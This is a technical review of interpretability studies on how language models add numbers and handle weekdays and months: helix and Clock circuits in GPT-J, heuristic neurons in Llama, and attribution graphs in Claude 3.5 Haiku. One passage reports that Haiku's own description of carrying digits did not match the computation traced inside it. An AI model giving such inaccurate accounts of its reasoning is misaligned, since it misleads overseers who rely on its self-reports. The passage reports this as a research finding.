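Kantamneni and Tegmark gave three models all 10,000 sums a + b with a and b between 0 and 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%, and all three were less accurate on larger numbers. These figures depend on the prompt. GPT-J did much better when the prompt also told it to output only a number. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) measured an accuracy of 55.9% with a bare sum as the prompt.

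The detailed account concerns GPT-J, which has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each:

1. GPT-J represents a and b as generalized helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy both helices to the last token, the equals sign.
3. The MLPs in layers 14–18, with some help from attention heads, turn the two helices into the helix of a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19–27, and a few more heads, read this helix and raise the logit of the answer.

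For 37 + 25, the last token would first receive the angles of both numbers. On the circle of period 10, these are 252° and 180°. They add up to 432°, which is the same as 72°, the position of numbers ending in 2. On the circle of period 100, the angles are 133.2° and 90°, which add up to 223.2°, the position of 62.

To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted helices to the residual stream at the last token and patched the fits into other runs. At some layers, the nine-coordinate helix for a + b restored the answer better than the top 27 principal components of the real activation.

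### Separating building from reading out

A component can raise the answer's logit directly, by writing something that the output weights read, or indirectly, by writing something that a later component uses. Ordinary activation patching measures the total of the two effects. Path patching changes only the direct route from the component to the logits, so it measures the direct effect alone. A component whose effect is nearly all direct is writing the answer, while one whose effect is mostly indirect is supplying information to later layers.

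Kantamneni and Tegmark found that patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads had 83.9% of the effect of patching them all. They then scored each of the 20 heads both as a carrier of a and b and as an output head. The carrier score is high if most of the head's effect is indirect and the helices of a and b reproduce that effect. The output score is high if most of the effect is direct and the helix of a + b reproduces it. They classed the four heads with the least clear scores as mixed.

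| Role | Heads | Layers | Tokens they attend to | What they output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a and b | 11 | 9–14, plus one each in 16 and 18 | a and b | Helices of a and b, mostly for later MLPs |
| Mixed | 4 | 15–18 | a, b and the last token | Helices of a, b and a + b, for later MLPs |
| Output the sum | 5 | 24–26, plus one in 19 | The last token | Helix of a + b, for the logits |

Only the mixed heads could be helping create the helix of the sum. To check how they had sorted the heads, the researchers replaced each head's output with the helices its role allows, and let the carriers and output heads act only by their expected route. This kept almost 80% of the effect of the 20 heads, or about two thirds of the effect of all 448. With no mixed heads, it kept 70%. The sorting is therefore a reasonable summary of what the heads do, but it leaves out a fair amount.

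The MLPs matter more. Patching 11 of them (layers 14 to 27 except 15, 24 and 25) had 95% of the effect of patching all 28. From layer 14 to 18, the helix of a + b fits the MLPs' outputs better and better, and most of their effect is indirect. From layer 19, the fit gets worse and more of the effect is direct. This is the main evidence that GPT-J first builds a representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it.

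Llama-3-8B-Instruct may have similar stages. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained linear probes on the model's last token and could read the sum almost perfectly from about layer 19. But with the logit lens, the correct answer first became the top prediction somewhere between layers 23 and 31.

### What the neurons read

A neuron's preactivation is its weighted sum of the residual stream, before the non-linear function is applied. GPT-J has more than 400,000 neurons, too many to patch one at a time, so Kantamneni and Tegmark estimated each one's importance from gradients. When they kept the top 4,587 neurons, about 1%, and set the rest to their averages, GPT-J still answered 80% of the prompts correctly.

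They modelled the preactivation of each of these neurons as

N(a, b) = Σₜ [ cₜ·t + Σ_T c_{T,t} cos(2π(t − d_{T,t})/T) ],

where t stands for a, b and a + b in turn, and T for the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each c is the strength of a term and each d is the number at which a wave peaks. For example, if a neuron's wave of period 10 in a has d = 3, it peaks when a is 3, 13, 23 and so on. The formula has 27 adjustable values per neuron, which is few compared with 10,000 sums.

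When these fits replaced the real preactivations, the model kept about 75% of its performance, which would mean answering roughly 60% of prompts correctly. The fits for neurons up to layer 18 rely mainly on the waves in a and b, while those for neurons in later layers rely more on the waves in a + b.

The neurons with the largest direct effects usually promote answers in a periodic pattern, often with the same period as the inputs they respond to. Many of these patterns also have a period of about 200, which Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest could separate sums below 100 from larger ones. Simple sines and cosines do not describe the patterns well, whereas in the modulo-113 network they accounted for almost all of the weights from the neurons to the logits.

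### The missing step

The neuron fits are weaker evidence for the Clock than they may seem, because a weighted sum of the coordinates of several helices is always a line plus some sines and cosines. If the residual stream contains the helices of a, b and a + b, the preactivation of any neuron that reads them will fit the formula, whatever the neuron then computes. The fits do show which helices each neuron reads, and so where in the network the change from a and b to a + b takes place.

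The step from the helix of the sum to the Clock has a similar weakness, because a good fit doesn't show how the model obtained the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark take the good fits as "compelling evidence" that all three models use the Clock, because they regard computing this helix as the crux of the algorithm. But any model that adds correctly has to represent the sum somewhere before it answers. A model that had memorised a table of sums could also write the results as helices, especially if its later layers promote answers in periodic patterns. The fit is still informative, since it shows that the sum has a periodic form and that later layers use it.

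The comparison with principal components doesn't help here either, because only the helix fit takes the correct sum as an input. A better baseline would be the average activation for each sum, which also uses the correct sum but doesn't assume a circular structure.

Kantamneni and Tegmark hypothesise that the model uses the Clock's identity for the cosine of a sum, but they could not isolate this calculation. In a blog post about the work, Kantamneni describes the process as "conceptually akin" to going from the cosines of a and b to the cosine of a + b, and he thinks models probably use several algorithms together. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) criticise this study and similar ones for focusing on the geometry of numbers without showing how a model computes with it.

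The circle of period 2 shows why the missing step matters. Its cosine is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. The Clock finds whether a sum is odd or even by multiplying the two numbers' cosines, but a model could instead add them and take the absolute value.

| a | b | Product of the cosines | Absolute value of their sum | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 1 | 2 | even |
| odd | odd | 1 | 2 | even |
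| even | odd | −1 | 0 | odd |

Subtracting 1 from the absolute value gives exactly the product. Both methods start from the same waves in a and b and end with the same wave in a + b, so fitting helices before and after the calculation can't show which one a model uses.

### Addition by numerical integration

The Pizza algorithm adds first and then applies a non-linear function, and GPT-J's circuit is well suited to this. Its heads add the helices of a and b into the same residual stream, and its neurons apply a non-linear function to weighted sums of them. However, GPT-J can keep the two helices in different directions and weight them separately, whereas the toy networks with constant attention can use only the average of the two points.

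Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the neurons of a Pizza network get the angle of the sum. They trained 151 transformers with constant attention on addition modulo 59. In these networks, averaging the two points gives waves with half the desired angle, w(a+b)/2. Each neuron reads such a wave with its own offset φ, applies ReLU, and writes to the logits a wave with an offset of 2φ. The offsets are spread almost evenly round the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral over all offsets:

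∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)).

The right-hand side is the Clock's score for the candidate answer c, multiplied by a constant. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, this estimate was on average within 3% to 5% of the exact integral for each of the four main frequencies. The result contains the product of cos(wa) and cos(wb), even though no part of the network has to multiply them. The simpler networks of He and colleagues rely on the same doubling of offsets.

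This network's logits also show the risk of identifying an algorithm from its output. The Pizza algorithm's logits should shrink when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, yet the Clock's formula explained 98% of the variation in the logits and the Pizza's only 86%. When Yip and colleagues split ReLU into a linear part and an absolute value, the Pizza's formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits that came from the absolute value, and the Clock's explained 85%.

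They trace the difference to a second, weaker wave in most neurons, with twice the main frequency. This wave adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) to the Pizza's factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. The extra term is largest when a and b are opposite each other on the circle, which is where the Pizza fails. If it had half the strength of the main term, the combined factor would stay between 0.5 and 0.75 for every pair of numbers, instead of ranging from 0 to 1. A network can therefore produce Clock-like scores while its neurons work like a Pizza.

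The evidence from GPT-J supports the Clock fairly well if the term means only that a model turns the angles of two numbers into the angle of their sum. Nobody has shown that GPT-J does this by multiplying sines and cosines, as in the textbook version. McCracken and colleagues re-examined the original Clock and Pizza networks of Zhong and colleagues and found that the neurons in both narrow down the answer to fuzzy sets of candidates in the same way.

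### Is it attention or the MLPs that add?

Attention multiplies in the standard Clock algorithm, but in GPT-J it mostly copies information, which the MLPs then combine. The fine-tuned GPT-2-XL that Zhou and colleagues studied seems to divide the work differently, since removing short waves from its attention outputs reduced accuracy far more than removing them from its MLP outputs.

Part of the conflict may come from the filters, which remove copied and calculated information alike. If GPT-2-XL has heads like those that carry a and b in GPT-J, removing their short waves would destroy the last digits before any MLP could combine them. The small effect of filtering the MLPs is harder to explain, because an MLP that works out the last digit of a sum has to write it somewhere. The MLPs may write it in directions that barely affect the logits, which Zhou and colleagues' filters would miss. Later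 heads may then convert it, much as GPT-J's five output heads pass on the sum. The two models may also add differently, particularly since one was trained extensively on sums.

Experiments on Llama models favour the MLPs. Mamidanna and colleagues tested how little communication between tokens Llama-3-8B needs. After about 15 of its 32 layers, they replaced each token's state with its average over many problems that had the same token in that position. A token for 37 could then carry information about 37 but not about the other numbers. They let the last token read the others in only two layers and blocked all communication between tokens after that.

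On sums of three numbers, the restricted model still solved 99.5% of the problems the full model could solve. On sums of two numbers, the share was 85.4%, and in Llama-3.1-8B it was 77.1%. GPT-J and Pythia fit this pattern less well.

In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) found an even sharper boundary when Llama-3-8B added numbers of up to three digits. Switching off all attention from layer 18 onwards left at least 99.9% of the correct answers intact, but starting one layer earlier left almost none. The MLPs can therefore finish the calculation at the last token without further attention after layer 17. This result doesn't rule out attention doing some of the combining while it copies the numbers, as in the textbook Clock, but Feucht and colleagues traced the combining step in Llama-3.1-8B to an MLP, where 28 neurons perform most of it.

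The toy networks of Zhong and colleagues suggest why this division of labour matters. The researchers varied how freely the attention weights could depend on the input. Networks with freer attention tended to learn the Clock, and those with more constant attention tended to learn the Pizza. Wider networks needed freer attention to learn the Clock, so a wide model whose heads mainly copy would tend to learn the Pizza. However, the widest toy network had a residual stream of 512 dimensions, compared with 4,096 in GPT-J, so the trend is only weak evidence about GPT-J.

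### Weaker evidence in Llama and Gemma

The helix of a + b has less causal effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama uses modified or additional algorithms because it has gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums after passing one of them through a non-linear function. But the Clock requires multiplication. A gated neuron could extract a wave in a with one weighted sum and a wave in b with the other, and so compute their product almost directly. Gated MLPs alone are therefore not a reason to expect a different algorithm.

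The poorer fit could also come from the choice of periods, since Feucht and colleagues also read features with periods 20 and 50 from Llama's representation of the sum. Refitting the helix with those two periods would be a simple check of this.

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence that sums are largely periodic in Llama, but not in Gemma4-12B-it. In Gemma, they searched for 22 directions at the last token such that swapping the activations along them between two problems also swaps the answers. Swapping along only the 11 directions most closely aligned with Fourier features recovered 23% of the full effect in Gemma, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B.

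Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time. The measurement comes from layer 43 of 48, just before Gemma writes the first digit, so it provides little evidence about how earlier layers combine the two numbers. Gemma does seem to compute the whole sum before it starts writing. Juan and colleagues took pairs of answers with the same first digit and swapped their activations in 13 directions that the output weights do not use to choose a digit. The first digit stayed the same, but in 77.6% of cases the second digit changed to match the other answer.

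Editing single digits of Llama-3-8B's answers gives another hint about how the model represents the sum. Yan (2026) changed one digit of an answer, for example turning 423 into 453, by moving the activation at the last token along a learned direction. A direction that changed the last digit correctly for one tens digit usually failed when the tens digit was different, but it worked again after a suitable rotation.

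A helix would produce this effect on its longer circles. On the circle of period 100, the twenties and the fifties lie on arcs 108° apart, so adding one moves the activation in a different direction for each. On the circle of period 10, adding one to any number ending in 3 moves the activation in the same direction. The rotations are therefore consistent with a helix whose longer circles matter, though other representations might produce them too.

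### How to find the combining step

Most follow-up studies look at Llama models rather than repeating the GPT-J analysis, but the GPT-J measurements would already support sharper tests. One test is to check whether the strength of the sum's features depends on the gap between a and b, as it does in a simple Pizza. If so, the period-10 feature would be weakest when the last digits of a and b differ by 5, as in 37 + 22. A strong dependence would be good evidence for a Pizza, but its absence would not prove a Clock, because the networks Yip and colleagues studied largely compensate for this weakness.

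Zhong and colleagues also compared how the logits respond to small changes in the representation of a and of b. The average similarity between the two responses was 99% in their typical Pizza network and 33% in their typical Clock network. To use this measure on GPT-J, researchers would have to account for the separate routes by which the two numbers reach the last token.

A more direct test would use the fitted neurons. Suppose a neuron in layers 14–18 has period-10 waves that peak when a ends in 3 and when b ends in 4. If the neuron helps to combine angles, it should push the sum's period-10 feature towards 7. More generally, it should write to the sum of the two positions where its input waves peak. In Yip and colleagues' toy network, the corresponding relation between input and output offsets was almost exact, with an R² above 0.99.

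Such a neuron might instead store the fact that 3 + 4 = 7. The shape of its response would distinguish the two explanations. Numerical integration needs smooth waves, so a neuron that takes part in it should respond almost as strongly when a ends in 2 or 4 as when it ends in 3. A neuron that stores a single fact should respond to that pair of digits and hardly at all to neighbouring pairs.

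## Is arithmetic in language models a collection of heuristics instead?

A language model could also reach the right answer with many simple rules, each narrowing the answer down a little. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that pretrained models do arithmetic this way, with a "bag of heuristics". In their account, each MLP neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or an answer between 150 and 180, and many of these neurons raise the logits of answers that fit. The models would then neither run a general algorithm nor memorize every sum.

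Kantamneni and Tegmark report the Clock algorithm in two of these four models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the studies give competing explanations of both.

### From the whole model to 3,200 neurons

Nikankin and colleagues mostly studied Llama 3 8B. They gave it bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four basic operations, with both numbers in each problem no larger than 300. To find which parts of the model matter, they replaced the output of one attention head or MLP at a time with its output on an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far the model's probabilities shifted towards that problem's answer.

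Only a few attention heads mattered, and three of them were used for all four operations. One copied the first operand to the last token, one copied the operator, and one copied the second operand. At the last token, the MLPs in the second half of the model had the largest effects, and linear probes could decode the answer there starting at about layer 16.

The researchers then kept only this circuit and set the other components to their averages. They scored the result by dividing the right answer's logit by the highest logit, and rescaled the score so the full model gets 1 and a model with every component averaged gets 0. The circuit scored 0.96 on average. Addition needed six heads, while multiplication needed 20 and still scored 0.90. The measure is lenient because a model that gives the right answer a logit of 19 and a wrong answer a logit of 20 would score 0.95 before rescaling.

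For each operation, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the last 16 layers were enough to keep the score high, for a total of 3,200. On average, the sets for two operations shared 54% of their combined neurons.

### Matching neurons to rules

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of operands. Many plots showed stripes, bands or grids, which the researchers used to draw up a list of rules. The table gives some of their examples from Llama 3 8B.

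| What the neuron responds to | Operation | Numbers it promotes most |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from 240 to 270 | Addition | 254, 255, 253, 256 |
| Answers with 6 as the tens digit | Addition | 164, 163, 464, 363 |
| Answers divisible by 8 | Subtraction | 192, 384, 288, 576 |
| Two equal operands | Subtraction | 0, 000, 006, 002 |
| A first operand from 0 to 50 | Addition | 922, 169, 322, 258 |

The first four neurons mostly promote numbers that fit their rule. The last one does not, and Nikankin and colleagues suggest that neurons like it pass information about an operand to later layers.

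An automatic procedure then compared every neuron with every rule. If a rule covers k problems, the procedure takes the k problems on which the neuron has the largest effect. If at least 60% of those problems fit the rule, the neuron counts as a match. For rules about the answer, the effect is the neuron's activation multiplied by how strongly it promotes the correct answer. Of the 3,200 neurons, 91% matched at least one rule.

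That figure would mean more with a baseline. A rule such as "the first operand is even" covers half of all problems, so a neuron that responded at random would score about 50%. The list of rules is also long, with 83 possible remainders for each operand and for the answer, plus the ranges and digit patterns. Researchers could get a baseline by shuffling each neuron's activations across the problems and counting how many neurons still get a label.

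### How simple rules can give an exact answer

Nikankin and colleagues use 226 − 68 = 158 as their running example. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. It can't single out 158 on its own, but it can in combination with a few neurons that follow other rules. In the simplified case below, that neuron and three invented ones each add 1 to the score of every number that fits its rule.

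| Rule | 158 | 157 | 153 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves 3 after division by 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only 158 fits all four rules. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, by different amounts, and some fail to respond to problems that fit their rule.

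### What happens without the rules?

Nikankin and colleagues tested the account with two kinds of ablation. In the first, they removed all the neurons labeled with a given rule and compared accuracy on 100 problems that fit the rule and 100 that did not. Accuracy usually fell more on the problems that fit. The average drop was 29 points, from 95%, so the model could often still answer correctly without any one rule. They attribute this to other rules that support the same answer, and to neurons that miss some of the problems they should respond to.

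In the second test, for each problem, they removed neurons whose rules matched its operands and answer. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not match. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

These tests show that the models depend on the neurons, but are weaker evidence that the neurons work as separate rules. The labels for answers already take into account how strongly a neuron promotes the correct answer, so removing neurons that promote 158 should damage 226 − 68 however the model computed 158. A model that used the Clock would also need such neurons to turn the angle of the sum into logits.

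The researchers also compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons, but those neurons gave the correct answer a slightly smaller total push. They conclude that the model fails because its rules promote the answer too weakly, rather than because it lacks rules. However, the difference was small, and one would expect a weak push towards the right answer in a wrong response under almost any account.

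Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals between training steps 23,000 and 143,000 to see when the rules develop. The neurons that ended up in the final set appeared gradually. At each earlier checkpoint, those already present accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. Removing matching neurons ruined accuracy at every checkpoint, and Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that a separate, algorithmic mechanism is unlikely. Step 23,000 was the first checkpoint with good arithmetic, so the analysis can't show what came before it. The gradual growth also doesn't favour rules over Fourier features, since Fu and colleagues saw those grow smoothly during pretraining too.

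### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic studied addition in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku without deciding on a list of rules beforehand. They trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They used these features to build attribution graphs, which show which features influence one another and the answer for a single prompt.

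For 36 + 59, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe two main paths:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. A feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

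An estimate near 92 and a final digit of 5 together give 95, since 85 and 105 are further from 92. When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The attribution graph for the longer prompt that included this question contained the same features as before, so the explanation did not match the calculation.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, tested the paths by reversing the sign of groups of features. Reversing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98 but kept the tens digit the same. Reversing the features for rough size disturbed the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. The exact wrong answers are hard to interpret. The final 8 in 98 looks like the result of adding 9 to itself, but by the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, and it gave 91.

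The feature for 6 + 9 works like an entry in a table of one-digit sums. Ameisen and colleagues explain why a model would need such entries. Suppose a neuron receives one contribution p(a) from the first number and another q(b) from the second, and is active when the total is positive. For any such neuron,

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)].

If a neuron adds a separate contribution from each operand, its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the neuron is active for both of the first two pairs, that total is positive, so its input for at least one of the other two must be positive too. A neuron that responds to every pair with a sum of 5 must therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. This is why the model can't detect a sum in one step from separate copies of the operands. The lookup features provide the intermediate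 step.

The same restriction applies to GPT-J's neurons, and it also shows why the Clock needs to multiply waves rather than add them. Llama's gated neurons can multiply, so the restriction doesn't apply to them.

Haiku's lookup features may be the combining step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. But the second network only approximates the model, with a reconstruction error of about 22%, and its training penalises having many features active at once. That penalty could favour sharp lookup-table features even if the model's own neurons respond in smooth, overlapping waves. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

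### Do the same parts work in words and code?

A general method of adding should work wherever a sum comes up, while a heuristic might be tied to the form of a problem. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 + 9 active in many texts other than arithmetic problems. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active at the predicted end time of a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The year is the volume number plus 1959, so the model has to add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

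In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) ran a broader test on three Llama 3 models. They wrote the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code, then ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer in each format. The three lists overlapped most when limited to the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. For addition and subtraction, keeping 100 to 500 neurons per layer and setting the others in those layers to their average activations preserved nearly all of the right answer's relative logit. Removing the shared neurons quickly lowered that logit, while removing random neurons had little effect.

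They also looked for problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the addition and subtraction errors, and 80% to 85% of the multiplication errors. This is good evidence that the later layers write answers in the same form in all three formats. It is weaker evidence about why the original runs failed, because the copied activations already carry the correct answer.

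The results for the rules themselves are more mixed. Naganna and colleagues used Nikankin and colleagues' procedure to label the shared neurons of Llama 3 8B separately for each format. The table shows how many neurons received the same types of rule in all three formats, and the average overlap in types between two formats (1 means identical).

| Operation | Same types in all three formats | Average overlap between two formats |
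|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 0.83 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.73 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 0.76 |
| Division | 24.8% | 0.67 |

The overlap is well above chance, but outside addition most of the neurons change at least one label between formats. A neuron can have several labels, so some of these changes may occur because a rule just misses the 60% threshold in one format. The neurons' importance is more consistent across formats than their labels are.

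### Rules as waves

Many of the rules are Fourier features under another name. A neuron that responds to even operands computes (1 + cos πa)/2, which is 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones, and cos πa is the wave of period 2. The rule "a leaves 2 after division by 5" is the sum of a constant and two waves:

(1/5) · [1 + 2cos(2π(a−2)/5) + 2cos(4π(a−2)/5)].

Their periods are 5 and 2.5, both of which Zhou and colleagues found in number embeddings.

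A neuron can also turn a single wave into a rule by responding only when the wave is above a threshold. A wave of period 10 that peaks at numbers ending in 8 has the value 1 there and 0.81 at numbers ending in 7 or 9, so a threshold of 0.9 gives the rule "ends in 8". A longer wave can give a range. If its period is 200 and it peaks at 165, a threshold of 0.88 makes the neuron respond to exactly the numbers from 150 to 180, as long as no number exceeds 300. A period of 100 is among the most common in GPT-J's neurons, and a neuron with that period could appear to follow a range rule on numbers below 100.

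The labelling procedure only ranks the problems by the size of the neuron's effect, so it can't distinguish a neuron that follows a sharp rule from one whose response varies smoothly. For example, a neuron whose response to an operand rose and fell smoothly with period 10, peaking at 8, would get a perfect score for "ends in 8".

Some rules are harder to express in Fourier terms. Ameisen and colleagues found important features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, and they say Fourier terms can't describe these features. Enough waves can reproduce any pattern over a limited range, so their claim must be that a few periods are not enough. Similarly, the neuron for multiples of 8 would need waves of period 8, which Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix does not include.

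Both descriptions also depend on human choices. Nikankin and colleagues drew up their rules by looking at plots, left out divisors that no neuron matched, and list human bias as a limitation. Kantamneni and Tegmark included the period 100 partly because people count in base 10. In Haiku, training produced the features, but researchers still grouped and named them by hand.

### What remains in dispute

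Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but call this "only a partial view", because many other features and rules contribute to the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark see the Clock as evidence that models trained on general text learn complex mathematical algorithms, but allow that it could be one method among several. Ameisen and colleagues consider the helix work complementary to theirs, but describe what they found in Haiku as several intermediate heuristics, not a coherent program.

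Part of the dispute is about terminology. In a review of earlier work, Yan lists the Clock as evidence for algorithms and the Fourier features of Zhou and colleagues as evidence for heuristics. The rules and the modulo-113 network's cosines both add up in no particular order, so the lack of order does little to settle the dispute. The substantive question is whether the neurons form one coordinated system, with peaks spaced so that their errors cancel for every pair of numbers, or whether the model learned each rule separately, leaving gaps between the rules.

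The studies of GPT-J also looked at different stages of the calculation. Nikankin and colleagues took their neurons from layers where a probe could already read the answer, from layer 17 onwards in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the model builds the sum in layers 14–18 and reads it out afterwards. So most of the GPT-J neurons with rules come from the read-out stage, and their labels can't explain how the model obtained the sum. In Llama 3 8B, the neurons do cover the layers where the model combines the operands, but about four fifths of the labels that Naganna and colleagues assigned for addition in symbols still describe the answer rather than the operands.

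The test problems differed as well. GPT-J got only 23% of additions right when Nikankin and colleagues used bare prompts and numbers up to 300, but 80.5% right when Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it instructions and numbers below 100. GPT-J may have a more regular method for small sums than for large ones. Models may also rely on the two methods to different degrees, since the evidence for rules is stronger in the Llama 3 models and the evidence for the Clock is stronger in GPT-J and Pythia.

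### Tests that could separate the accounts

One test is whether a model can add pairs of numbers that were absent from its training data. The modulo-113 network trained on 30% of the pairs and then solved nearly all the others, because rotation works the same way for every pair. A table of last digits would have no entry for a combination missing from the training data. Researchers could train a model on text without any sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, then test it on 36 + 59. They would also have to find and exclude less obvious sums, such as the volume numbers in citations.

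Longer numbers are a less useful test of whether a model uses the Clock. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) reports on a Llama-3.2-1B model fine-tuned on arithmetic. Probes at the answer position could recover the last digits of both operands, but almost nothing about the last digit of the sum. Even where the representation improved, accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits than those in training. This is evidence against a fully general procedure for addition, but not against the Clock in particular, because combining angles within one token doesn't let a model carry between tokens.

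Removing a whole period from the representation of the sum would test whether the neurons form one system. If they do, removing both the sine and the cosine of period 10 should weaken all last digits about equally. If they instead implement separately learned rules, the damage should be uneven, because the remaining rules would support some answers more than others. The filters that Zhou and colleagues applied to GPT-2-XL produced very regular errors, which fits a coordinated system, but that model had been fine-tuned on sums. The test would be practical in Llama-3.1-8B, where the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found fall into groups by period.

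The most direct comparison would use the GPT-J neurons whose inputs Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced with fitted waves. Researchers could replace the same neurons with on/off versions of the rules, allow the same number of adjustable values per neuron, and compare how many sums the model gets right with each version. They could fit both versions on some pairs of numbers and test them on the rest, so that neither version has an advantage just because it has more patterns to choose from.

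## Are weekdays and months stored on circles, and does the model use them?

Calendar questions are an obvious place to look for the toy algorithm because weekdays and months repeat in cycles. Two days after Saturday is Monday, which is addition modulo 7, and four months after October is February, which is addition modulo 12. A model could answer such questions by rotating a point on a circle. Several models have these circles, and moving a day's representation to another position on its circle changes the answer. But recent experiments suggest that the weekday circle is seven separate points, and that the positions between them have no meaning.

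### Finding circles with sparse autoencoders

Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions. Training penalises the autoencoders for using many directions at once, so a single direction often represents something recognisable, such as a mention of Monday.

Two directions can span the plane of a circle, but almost every point then needs both. The sparsity penalty therefore favours learning many directions spread around the circle and using only a few for each point. Directions for the same circle tend to be similar, so Engels and colleagues grouped similar directions and plotted the part of the activations that each group reconstructs. They first tested this on artificial data containing two circles, inspired by those in modular-addition networks, and recovered both almost exactly.

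Researchers sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half of the groups. In one group, the weekdays lay on a circle in calendar order. Two other groups had similar circles, one for the months and one for the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, the researchers inspected about 2,000 groups and again found circles for weekdays and months, but nothing else as clear. They don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses most of them.

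A circular plot doesn't show that the circle is a single feature, since one can plot any two unrelated features against each other. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it in either of these ways:

- Into independent parts, like the latitude and longitude of a place.
- Into parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog that each have their own direction.

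The weekday circle doesn't split into two independent coordinates. With Monday at 0°, Tuesday and Sunday both have a cosine of 0.62, but their sines are 0.78 and −0.78. Knowing the cosine therefore narrows the sine to at most two values, and rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence. The circle also doesn't split into two features that are rarely active together, because most days have a sizeable value on both axes.

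Engels and colleagues scored the 1,000 groups from GPT-2 on the two conditions and ranked them. The weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The scores depend only on how the activations are distributed, so a high rank is not evidence that the model uses the circle.

### What happens when the day moves?

To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues needed models that could answer calendar questions. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions right and Llama 3 8B got 29. On month questions, Mistral got 125 of 144 right and Llama got 143. Both models did no better than chance when the same kind of problem was written as modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

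Of Mistral's 37 errors on the two tasks, 30 were exactly one day or month too early, and only one was exactly one too late. An imprecise angle should produce late answers about as often as early ones, so these errors look more like a systematic mistake, such as counting the starting day as the first. On weekdays, Llama instead answered Tuesday or Thursday in 18 of its 20 mistakes, whatever the question.

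Moving a weekday to a new position on a fitted circle changed the models' answers, but a flexible probe might have produced that result by finding a convenient plane. A second version of the experiment makes this explanation much less likely because it used the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found in layer 8 of Mistral without weekday labels. Fitting a circle within that plane leaves only about four adjustable numbers for seven days, too few to put the days in an arbitrary order.

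Moving the day within this plane put the new answer ahead of the old one by an average of 2.01 logits, or odds of about 7 to 1. The original probe achieved 2.58 at the same layer. But the autoencoder's plane worked better elsewhere in the model. In layer 6 it put the new answer ahead by 2.32 logits, while the probe fitted to layer 8 had almost no effect there.

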